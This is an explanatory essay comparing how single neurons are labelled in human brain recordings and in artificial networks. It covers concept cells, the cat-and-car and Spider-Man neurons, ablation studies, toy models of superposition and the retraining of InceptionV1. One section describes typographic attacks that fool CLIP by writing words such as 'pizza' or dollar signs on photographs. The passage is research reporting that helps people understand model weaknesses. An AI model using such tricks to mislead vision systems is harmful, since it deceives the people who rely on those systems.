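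where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the word's embedding without context, $\mathbf{w}$ is the cell's preferred axis, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of the word $k$ places earlier. Suppose "bank" alone adds 2 spikes to a cell's firing and "river" alone adds 6. If "river" comes shortly before "bank" and has a weight of 0.5, the response to "bank" is 2 + 3 = 5. If the earlier word is "money", and money adds nothing, the response is 2. No single number describes this cell's response to "bank".

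Attention in a transformer does something similar, with weights that depend on the words themselves. Katlowitz and colleagues estimated weights for the cells and for GPT-2 by the same procedure. At the best layer and number of preceding words, the average correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.23, which means they share about 5% of their variation. The correlation was significant for 16% of the words tested individually.

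Even this modest match might have another explanation. In a story, a word about food often follows other words about food, so a cell that responds only to the current word will also seem to respond to earlier ones. Nastase (2026, *Open reviews*) raised this problem, called autocorrelation, in a review of the preprint *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*. The researchers had compared their results with shuffled words, but shuffling destroys the natural order that causes the problem. Nastase recommended shifting the recording in time relative to the story instead, which keeps the order of both.

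Katlowitz and colleagues acknowledge that autocorrelation can produce false effects. In one check on a fifth of the test data, the influence of earlier words was no longer significant, which they attribute to the smaller amount of data. Context probably does affect these cells, since other analyses also suggest this, but the evidence that the cells use something like a transformer's attention is weak.

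Nastase also questioned the word "semantic" in the preprint's title and suggested "linguistic", because some of the cells' firing varied with a word's position in its clause, which is not part of its meaning. The published title uses "linguistic".

### Cells that change while the relations between words persist

Yan and Hayden compared three formulas for each cell. The first used only the current word, the second added the effect of context, and the third let context change how the cell responded to the word. The third worked best for nearly every context length they tried. About a quarter of the cells showed a significant response only under the third formula, which is the language version of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

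The cells' tuning to nouns also changed from one story to the next in all 15 patients. The relations between words were more stable. Two nouns that produced similar patterns in one story tended to do so in another, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with about zero for mismatched words. A rotation of the axes would change the tuning of individual cells in this way while preserving the relations between words.

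Something similar happens when people switch between speaking and listening. Балабанова (2026), in *Гиппокамп оказался важен не только для памяти*, describes a study of 625 hippocampal cells in 15 patients who talked with relatives and laboratory staff. The cells' patterns for words were similar in the two conditions but slightly rotated. *Mirror manifolds*, a preprint on the same question, explains that this could be useful because a listener who hears someone mention their hand must keep track of whose hand it is but also use what they know about hands in general.

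*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports that bilingual patients may have "translation neurons", whose responses to equivalent words, such as "earth" and "tierra", are correlated. But Baylor College of Medicine says that the brain does not seem to rely on one-to-one translation cells, and that the pattern of relations among concepts is what persists across languages.

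These results seem to conflict with those of Rey and colleagues and Bausch and colleagues, who found that most cells kept their preferences when the context changed. But those two groups began with people or objects that had already produced strong responses in individual cells, while the Baylor researchers analysed responses to all the nouns in a story. A cell might respond to Jackie Chan in every story even if its much weaker responses to ordinary nouns change with the context.

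Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People* describes hippocampal cells that were selective for a particular noun and became active again when the patient read a pronoun referring to it. The label "responds to this word" would be too narrow for such a cell.

### Why the studies can all be right

The Massachusetts studies recorded from the cortex and the Baylor studies from the hippocampus, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between brain areas. Much of it could also arise within one population of cells. Suppose 100 cells all respond weakly to both grammar and meaning, and a test has an independent 30% chance of detecting each response. On average, the test will detect both responses in nine cells, exactly one in 42, and neither in 49. Of the 51 cells with a detected response, 82% will look like specialists, even though they all respond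 to both grammar and meaning.

A population of cells can represent something clearly even when hardly any of the cells would pass a test for it individually. Suppose each cell's average firing differs between nouns and verbs by 0.2 standard deviations of its trial-to-trial noise. With equal numbers of nouns and verbs and bell-shaped noise, the best guess from one cell is right about 54% of the time. The best guess from 100 such cells is right about 84% of the time if their noise is independent.

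Whether a cell counts as selective also depends on the choice of labels. A cell that responds strongly to "soup", "lizard", "rain" and "hat" might not count as selective for any of Jamali and colleagues' nine classes, because no class contains more than one of those words. It would then be unselective in their study but polysemantic in Yan and Hayden's. The two labels are compatible because they describe different properties of the cell's firing.

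### What a label chosen in advance can hide

An experiment that tests cells for nine classes of meaning cannot detect a preference for any other class. For example, a cell that responds to wet things may prefer some words for food, animals and nature, and an experimenter who tests only those classes will probably record a weak preference for each. Embeddings offer many more possible labels, but only those that a language model has learned. This limits what we can conclude about similarity between brains and language models, because the models supplied the features that the researchers looked for in the cells.

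A label can also be wrong because the cell responds to a simpler property. Nouns and verbs differ in length, sound and typical position, so a cell that follows one of these properties may look like a noun cell. In *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested several properties together in ten patients listening to stories. Some cells mainly followed the loudness of the speech and others its linguistic content. The responses to sound came earlier and were briefer. Someone who tested only for meaning could easily have mislabelled the cells that followed sound.

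The evidence from the two areas gives these results on the five tests:

| Test | Cortical cells with a grammar or meaning label | Hippocampal cells during stories |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Fair: meaning labels carry over to new stories but weaken without sentence context | Poor for one fixed label |
| Range | Poor: preferences are graded and responses overlap | Poor: most cells respond to many words |
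| Use | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Basis | Some evidence, if grammar and meaning overlap less than chance predicts | Weak: relations between words are more stable than single cells |
| Completeness | Poor | Poor |

Some of the evidence for the first entry comes from three of Jamali and colleagues' participants, who also heard short stories. A decoder trained on nine cells' responses to sentences identified the class of a word in the stories 28% of the time. The hippocampal evidence comes mostly from one research group, and several of the group's studies used the same set of stories, so those studies are not fully independent.

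None of the studies silenced a cell to see whether the patient would misunderstand a word. Katlowitz (2025) reports that hippocampal cells continue to process word meaning in patients under general anaesthesia, which is a reason to be careful about inferring from recordings that a patient uses the information a cell carries.

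## The cat-and-car neuron and the Spider-Man neuron in image models

In an artificial network, a researcher can silence a single unit with a line of code, which no experimenter can do to a chosen cell while a patient follows a story. The researcher can also record every unit, show it a million pictures and design new pictures for it. Much of the early work of this kind used image networks. Researchers described its two best-known neurons, one that responds to cats and cars and one that responds to Spider-Man, between 2017 and 2021, in networks that newer models have long since replaced.

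Most of these networks are convolutional, so a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. A unit for wheels can therefore respond to a wheel anywhere, and its output is a map of how strongly it responded at each position.

### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described neuron 55 in its mixed4e layer in *Feature Visualization* (2017). One of their methods was to search a large set of photographs for those that activate a neuron most. This can mislead when things occur together. If every photograph of a saddle also shows a horse, we cannot tell from the top images whether the neuron responds to the saddle or the horse.

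Their other method was to synthesize an image. A program starts from random noise, calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that look like nothing in a photograph, so researchers penalize fine noise or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. Most of what appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, rather than because it happened to be near something that did.

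A single synthesized image may show only part of what a neuron responds to, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also generated several images at once, using an optimization that favoured differences between them. For one neuron, a single image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but the varied set suggested fur. The photographs that activated the neuron supported the fur interpretation, since one showed a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

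For neuron 55, the varied set of synthesized images contained cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They reject the explanation that it detects a single feature shared by cats and cars, such as a shape common to eyes and headlights, because the synthesized images show whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. This is a good argument, but it rests on pictures rather than counts, and *Feature Visualization* itself warns that rewarding differences between images can add unrelated details such as eyes.

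In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already described a similar neuron, whose synthesized image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. But *Zoom In* used the cat-and-car neuron to illustrate the word "polysemantic" and explained why such neurons are a problem. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible relations, and nobody can read them separately. Olah and colleagues suggested superposition as the cause. Cammarata, one of those colleagues, now thinks they misread the evidence, partly because he retrained a version of InceptionV1 with a better architecture and found almost every last-layer neuron easy to interpret.

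Even in 2020, Olah and colleagues did not consider the cat-and-car neuron typical. They had studied InceptionV1's curve detectors much more closely and found that these behave like the edge cells in V1. When they rotated a picture that activated one detector, that detector responded less and the detector for the next orientation responded more. They also used only their account of how a curve detector works to set its weights by hand, which nobody can do for a cell in V1, and the result behaved much like the original.

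### Do single units beat random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had doubted that single units were special. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer for image $x$, the image's value along a direction $v$ is $\phi(x) \cdot v$. They found the images with the highest values for single units and for random directions, and checked whether the images in each set had anything in common.

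In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit, meaning those that activated it most, shared a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction shared either a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. In AlexNet, units and random directions also both gave sets of photographs that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between units and random directions, but they judged the sets by eye and did not report how many units or directions gave coherent sets.

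Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They gathered pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the region $M$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this with the region $L$ that a concept covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

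IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their IoU, calculated over all the pictures, was above 0.04.

They then rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, multiplying the activations of its 256 units by a random rotation matrix $Q$. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers as before, so only the axes have changed. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If any direction detected concepts as well as a single unit does, the number should have stayed about the same. This is a cleaner test than the one Higgins and colleagues used on face cells, which replaced the cells with averages.

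However, the threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and a concept covers another 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, so the hit rate and purity can both be below 8%. The comparison between units and rotated axes is still fair because both had to pass the same threshold, but a label that passes can still be wrong. Among units in the last layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written.

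A later test of one unit supports the same point. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for aeroplanes in a network trained without an "aeroplane" label. On new photographs, the unit distinguished planes from other things with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its success rates on the two groups. But only two of the 1,000 classes in those photographs were planes. If both success rates were 85.6%, only about 1% of the images above the activation threshold would show a plane.

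The results of 2013 and 2017 seem to contradict each other, but a small example shows how both can be right. Suppose a layer has two units, one for dogs and one for cars, and we also measure a slanted direction, 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second:

| | Dog unit | Car unit | Slanted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog photograph | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Typical car photograph | 0 | 10 | 6 |

If photographs of the same thing differ by less than 1 in either direction, the top images for the slanted direction are all dogs, and anyone who sees only those will call it a dog direction. At a lower threshold, its images also include cars, but the dog unit's images are still all dogs. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the top few images, while Bau and colleagues used a wider range of activations and counted each concept once, however many directions matched it. In the experience reported in *Feature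 Visualization*, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than units do, which fits both results.

The rotation test is also limited because it compares units only with random directions. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction mixes all of them, with a typical weight of 1/16 each. The test therefore does not show that units are better than well-chosen directions. A network also does not need aligned units to work. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in the same AlexNet, but accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50% without it.

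### Removing selective units

A unit can match a concept without the network making any use of it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by switching units off. They first scored how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

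Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8. They then fixed each unit at zero in turn and measured how much worse the network performed.

If networks relied most on their selective units, removing more selective units should do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection also used to train InceptionV1, selective units mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading. Thomas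 and French drew a similar lesson from monkey cells, but they only left cells out of an analysis, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed units from the network itself.

Most of the negative correlation came from early layers. This may be because an early unit for edges is not selective for any class, but nearly everything later in the network depends on it. The score also measures selectivity only for whole classes, so a wheel unit that responds to cars, buses and bicycles would get a low score even though its label is clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features.

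Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also found that overall accuracy hides damage to single classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

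For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since some class will do badly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, and accuracy on the worst-hit classes fell less. Removing more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in the worst-hit class. Both groups' measurements can therefore be correct, because removing a selective unit greatly lowers accuracy on a few classes but barely changes the average.

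The 2020 study of the aeroplane unit also removed groups of units. Its network had 512 units in the last convolutional layer, and the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it only to 77.7%. The network thus recognises a ski resort with a small group of units, each of which also helps recognise other scenes, as in a sparse code.

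The same researchers found stronger evidence that a network uses its labeled units when they studied one that generates pictures. Switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels from its outdoor scenes and left other objects intact. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. Both effects matched the units' labels, though each took 20 units together.

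### The Spider-Man neuron

All these networks learned from pictures alone or from pictures sorted into classes. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, combines a network for images with a network for text, and learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Captions often name people, so CLIP can match them better if it registers who is in a picture as well as what. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image network. They sampled 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. They could not explain the other 6%.

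Neuron 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Concept cells are known for this kind of invariance, and Goh and colleagues compared the neuron with the Halle Berry cell. They contrasted both with a face neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

The Spider-Man neuron, neuron 244, is less selective than its name suggests. It also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons and other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, whereas the Halle Berry cell did not respond to pictures of other people as Catwoman. The evidence for neuron 244 also comes mainly from the images and words that activate it most, and these cannot provide the kind of invariance score that Quian Quiroga and colleagues calculated for their cells. But the comparison may exaggerate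 the difference in selectivity, because the patients saw only about 90 pictures. The Halle Berry cell might have responded to many other things if the patient had seen millions.

Goh and colleagues tested a neuron for Donald Trump more thoroughly. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and someone who could not see the activations sorted the images into categories. Of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. These figures measure purity, and Goh and colleagues note that they do not show how often images related to Trump activate the neuron.

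The label for another neuron depends on how strongly it responds. Its strongest activations came from African flags and country names, but its moderate ones, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. A label based only on the top images would miss most of what the neuron responds to.

Neurons for one person are also exceptions, because CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every version that Goh and colleagues examined. OpenAI says that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but that its researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

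### Fooling CLIP with written words

Since so many neurons responded to both a thing and its name, Goh and colleagues suspected that writing could make the model misclassify images. They wrote "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua that CLIP had classified correctly. CLIP then gave "pizza" a probability of 84% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. They also tested 1,000 photographs, with writing that covered less than 8% of the pixels. Adding the word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" 95% of the time, and adding dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" 36% of the time.

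Goh and colleagues got the idea for the piggy-bank attack from a neuron for piggy banks that also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Its responses correctly predicted a mistake that the whole model would make. This is some evidence that the model uses the neuron, but it is weaker than it looks, because writing on a picture changes many neurons at once. A direct test would silence the neuron and see whether dollar signs still fooled the model. The researchers found other attacks, including "pizza", by trying out the names of classes, without looking at any neuron.

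The evidence for CLIP's emotion neurons is more direct. Goh and colleagues gave the model a blank image, raised the activation of one such neuron, and found that the image now matched the corresponding emotion word better. They also built a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes that used only three neurons per class on average, and the right class was among its top five predictions 56% of the time. That accuracy was low for 2021, but high for a classifier that used so few neurons.

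CLIP may still have detected the dog in these attacks. It had to choose one class name for a picture that contained both a dog and the word "pizza", and either name describes part of the picture. But the attacks do show a drawback of invariance. A neuron that responds equally to a thing and its name does not distinguish them, so a researcher who reads only that neuron can't either. The Halle Berry cell has the same limitation, but the patient could presumably tell a photograph from a written name, because other cells respond differently to the two.

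The two neurons do as follows on the five tests:

| Test | Cat-and-car neuron | Spider-Man neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Poor for "cat", better for "cat or car front" | Good across photographs, drawings and text, but it also responds to spiders and other characters |
| Range | Unknown: the evidence is mostly about strong responses | Unknown; similar neurons respond weakly to related people |
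| Use | No direct evidence; removing units in similar networks harms particular classes | Indirect: writing changes CLIP's answers, but nobody silenced this neuron |
| Basis | Fair for units in such networks, against random directions only | Fair, but Goh and colleagues relied on their impressions |
| Completeness | Poor: other units also respond to cars | Unknown; most people have no neuron of their own |

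The first row depends on what counts as one thing. CLIP also has a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the concepts may have been hard to tell apart early in training. Spiders and Spider-Man are also linked largely by a name. To someone who had never heard of the comics, neuron 244 would seem to respond to spiders and men in red suits, a mixture about as odd as cats and cars.

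## A toy network that stores more features than it has units

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that superposition was why one neuron responded to both cats and cars, but nobody had clearly shown a network that worked this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The true features of a real network are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether two of them share a unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented the features themselves and trained networks small enough for them to read every weight.

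### Five features at 72-degree steps

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ hidden units, $h = Wx$, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The network then has to rebuild the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, $W^T$ reads the features back along the same directions, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each result. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the total squared error, with each feature's squared error multiplied by its importance.

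With five features and two hidden units, only two directions can be at right angles. If the features are rare and equally important, training spreads their directions like the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active, a reading along any other feature's direction picks up some of it, which is called interference. For directions of length 1, the interference is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for the two further away.

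ReLU removes the negative interference. A negative bias can remove the rest, provided the directions are a little longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, an active feature of value 1 comes back as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and each neighbour as 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. Here is what this network returns for features A to E, in order around the pentagon:

| Active, with value 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
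|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output omits both active features and includes one that is absent. The directions of A and C add up to 0.62 times the direction of B, so the two hidden units have the same values as they would if only B were active, at 0.62. The patterns for *key* and *shoe* produced *bell* in the same way.

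The bias also distorts single features. The network outputs 0.28 for an input of 0.5, and zero for anything below 0.31. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained had only a slight negative bias, presumably as a compromise between this error and the interference.

### Why rare features can share

Suppose the five features appear one at a time with value 1. Leaving three of them out gives a total squared error of 3. Without ReLU, a pentagon with directions of length 1 gives an error of 5 × (2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 7.5, and shortening the directions never brings the total below 3. With ReLU, only the neighbours interfere, and the error falls to 5 × 2 × 0.309², or about 0.95, even without a bias.

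The saving shrinks when several features are often active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of unequal importance and varied how often each was active. The middle column gives the share of inputs with more than one active feature, among inputs with any:

| Each feature is active | Several at once | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | The two most important features at right angles, the others left out |
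| 20% of the time | 39% | The four most important in two opposite pairs, the fifth left out |
| 10% of the time | 20% | All five in a pentagon |

In an opposite pair, two features share one axis, with positive numbers representing one feature and negative numbers the other. This works perfectly until both are active. Values of 0.9 and 0.4 then partly cancel, leaving 0.5 on the axis, and are read out as 0.5 and 0. The nonlinearity is essential to this scheme. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear readout of two such features leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

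To see what importance does, take two features and one hidden unit, and ignore the bias. Each feature is active with probability $p$, and the second is $I$ times as important as the first. Leaving out the second costs $Ip/3$ on average, because the square of a random value between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. An opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active. Each then loses the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the cost is $(1+I)p^2/6$. For a second feature no more important than the first, sharing is therefore better when

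$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

A feature one tenth as important as the other should share the unit only if both are active less than 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues also found that their trained networks switched abruptly between leaving a feature out, storing it in a shared dimension and storing it in its own dimension. They compare these switches to a phase change such as freezing.

Which features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made two features mutually exclusive, training put them in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if the network had enough dimensions.

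### Mixed neurons without superposition, and the reverse

No single hidden unit of the pentagon network has a meaning of its own. If $O$ is any rotation, replacing $W$ with $OW$ leaves $W^TW$ unchanged, so the pentagon can be rotated to any angle without changing the outputs. The network has no privileged basis, because no nonlinearity acts on the hidden units separately. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream.

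A rotation can make every unit polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose two units represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each unit responds to both features. For this reason, the survey by Shi and colleagues defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by what neurons respond to.

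Superposition can also exist when every neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a language model has 30 layers of 16,000 neurons, all adding their output to a residual stream 4,000 numbers wide. Even if each neuron represents a different feature, 480,000 directions have to share 4,000 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that compression is more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

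If a single layer of 40 neurons has to represent 100 features, at least one neuron must respond to more than one of them. People call such a neuron polysemantic if those features look unrelated.

Elhage and colleagues gave a second toy network a privileged basis by applying ReLU to the hidden units too, so that $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$ and rotating the units before the ReLU changes the result. The ReLU encourages features to align with individual neurons, but rarity works against this. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature as long as features were active at least half the time. When features were active 4% of the time or less, each one used a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. At frequencies in between, the same network could contain some neurons that represented one feature and others that represented several.

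A third network, with 40 neurons, was trained to output the absolute values of 100 features. It showed that networks can compute with features in superposition, as well as store them. At moderate sparsity, many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron fails the test of range, although it looks monosemantic to anyone who examines only its strongest activations.

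Polysemantic neurons can also appear when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Networks start training with random weights, so a unit may by chance respond slightly to two unrelated features. Regularisation (a penalty added to the training objective) or noise in the units can then strengthen both responses. In a simplified example, if each of 100 features settles at random on one of 1,000 units, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. About five pairs will therefore share one, although at least 900 units remain unused. A polysemantic neuron is thus only weak evidence that a network has too few units for its features.

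The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds further possibilities, such as features that the network represents nonlinearly. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical unit that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Entropy rises in both cases, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic.

### A car among the dog units

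Elhage and colleagues thought their theory fit real networks. In InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. The toy model predicts this rise if later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges.

The original example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car detector in one layer seemed to feed a set of dog units in the next. They concluded that the network stored "car" as a pattern across the dog units, from which later neurons could recover it.

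A later neuron can detect a car even if no unit in the layer it reads from stands for cars. Suppose that layer has three dog units, each of which reaches 1 for its own kind of dog and 0 for the other two kinds, and that a car activates all three at 0.4. If the later neuron adds up the three activations and subtracts 1.1, it gets 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 for any one dog and doesn't fire, but it gets 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 for a car and fires.

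Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 uses the combination. The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how his team used automated agents to trace the circuit by following gradients and cutting connections. Under the new interpretation, the "dog units" detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The car signal picks up this information about pose and continues to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. The old label came from synthesized images, which tended to turn into dogs because the training set contains so many dogs. Cammarata similarly thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes.

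If he is right about the missing reader, the circuit is not an example of superposition, because the theory requires that the network can recover what it stores. He also knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. Losing the best-known example removes evidence for superposition but does not show that it is absent from the rest of the network. The new label, "faces the camera", also has to pass the same tests as the old one.

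### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in the retrained network, compared with almost none in the original. He kept the network's size and training data the same, but used architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Better tools cannot explain the whole difference, because the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it.

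In the toy model, superposition depends on the number of units and on how rare and important the features are. Cammarata's comparison used the same number of units and the same photographs, so a shortage of neurons is a poor explanation for why the original network was hard to interpret. He blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow". Someone who favours superposition can reply that a different architecture may learn different features, which may be fewer or less rare. The comparison would also be more convincing if people with no stake in the hypothesis judged which neurons are easy to interpret.

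He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, but they didn't look more arbitrary. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version had separate neurons for specific kinds. If small networks made up for their lack of neurons by packing in unrelated features, their neurons should have looked more arbitrary.

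Cammarata ran a more extreme test on layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, cutting it from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Curves are common in photographs, and the toy model predicts the most sharing for rare features, so this is a weaker test of superposition than it first appears. Shrinking a late layer in the same way would be more informative.

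The toy model can also produce coarse units. If two features nearly always occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum and ignores their difference. This doesn't explain a neuron that responds to many kinds of car, since most photographs of a van show no saloon. An image network has to build "van" and "saloon" from the same wheels and windows, so one unit for both is easier to build than one unit for vans and violins. The toy model leaves out this advantage because it receives its features ready-made.

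### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing, then extends to something related, and then to something related to the extension. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first extension is based on spelling and the second on meaning. Anyone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

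The report by 高 gives a visual example. A neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in a field of flowers, and eventually to green broccoli. Each step makes sense, but the whole set has no single property in common.

This flexibility is also the idea's weakness, because with enough steps we can connect almost any two things. For example, cats go to vets, vets drive vans, and vans are like cars. Defenders of grandmother cells face the same problem when they look for one label to cover everything a cell responds to. Recursive generalization is testable because it predicts the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings during training. The neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and it should not acquire the last meaning if the middle one never appears in the training data. Cammarata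 says that the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop, including the ones that are hardest to interpret in the original InceptionV1.

He calls his essay a working hypothesis. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. That is too dismissive of the retraining experiment, which other groups can repeat.

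### How to tell the two explanations apart

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. If superposition is the cause, features that share a neuron should tend to be ones that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. If recursive generalization is the cause, each thing a neuron responds to should be related to another thing it responds to. Researchers could test this by collecting everything that activates each neuron in a large random sample. People who don't know which neuron each item came from would rate how closely the items are related, and researchers would then compare the ratings for items from the same neuron with those for items from different neurons.

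A second experiment would vary how rare a feature is. Researchers could train the same architecture on the same number of photographs, with a tenth as many dogs. The toy model predicts that dog features will share more neurons with unrelated features. If individual neurons come to cover many breeds instead, that would favour Cammarata's account.

The most direct evidence for superposition would be a neuron that responds to a pattern across several others. Researchers would need to find such a neuron, which was missing from the car circuit, and show that it cancels the other neurons' responses to their usual features and that its output changes as predicted when the pattern is removed. For a language model, it also helps to look at what neurons add to the output, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* does (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

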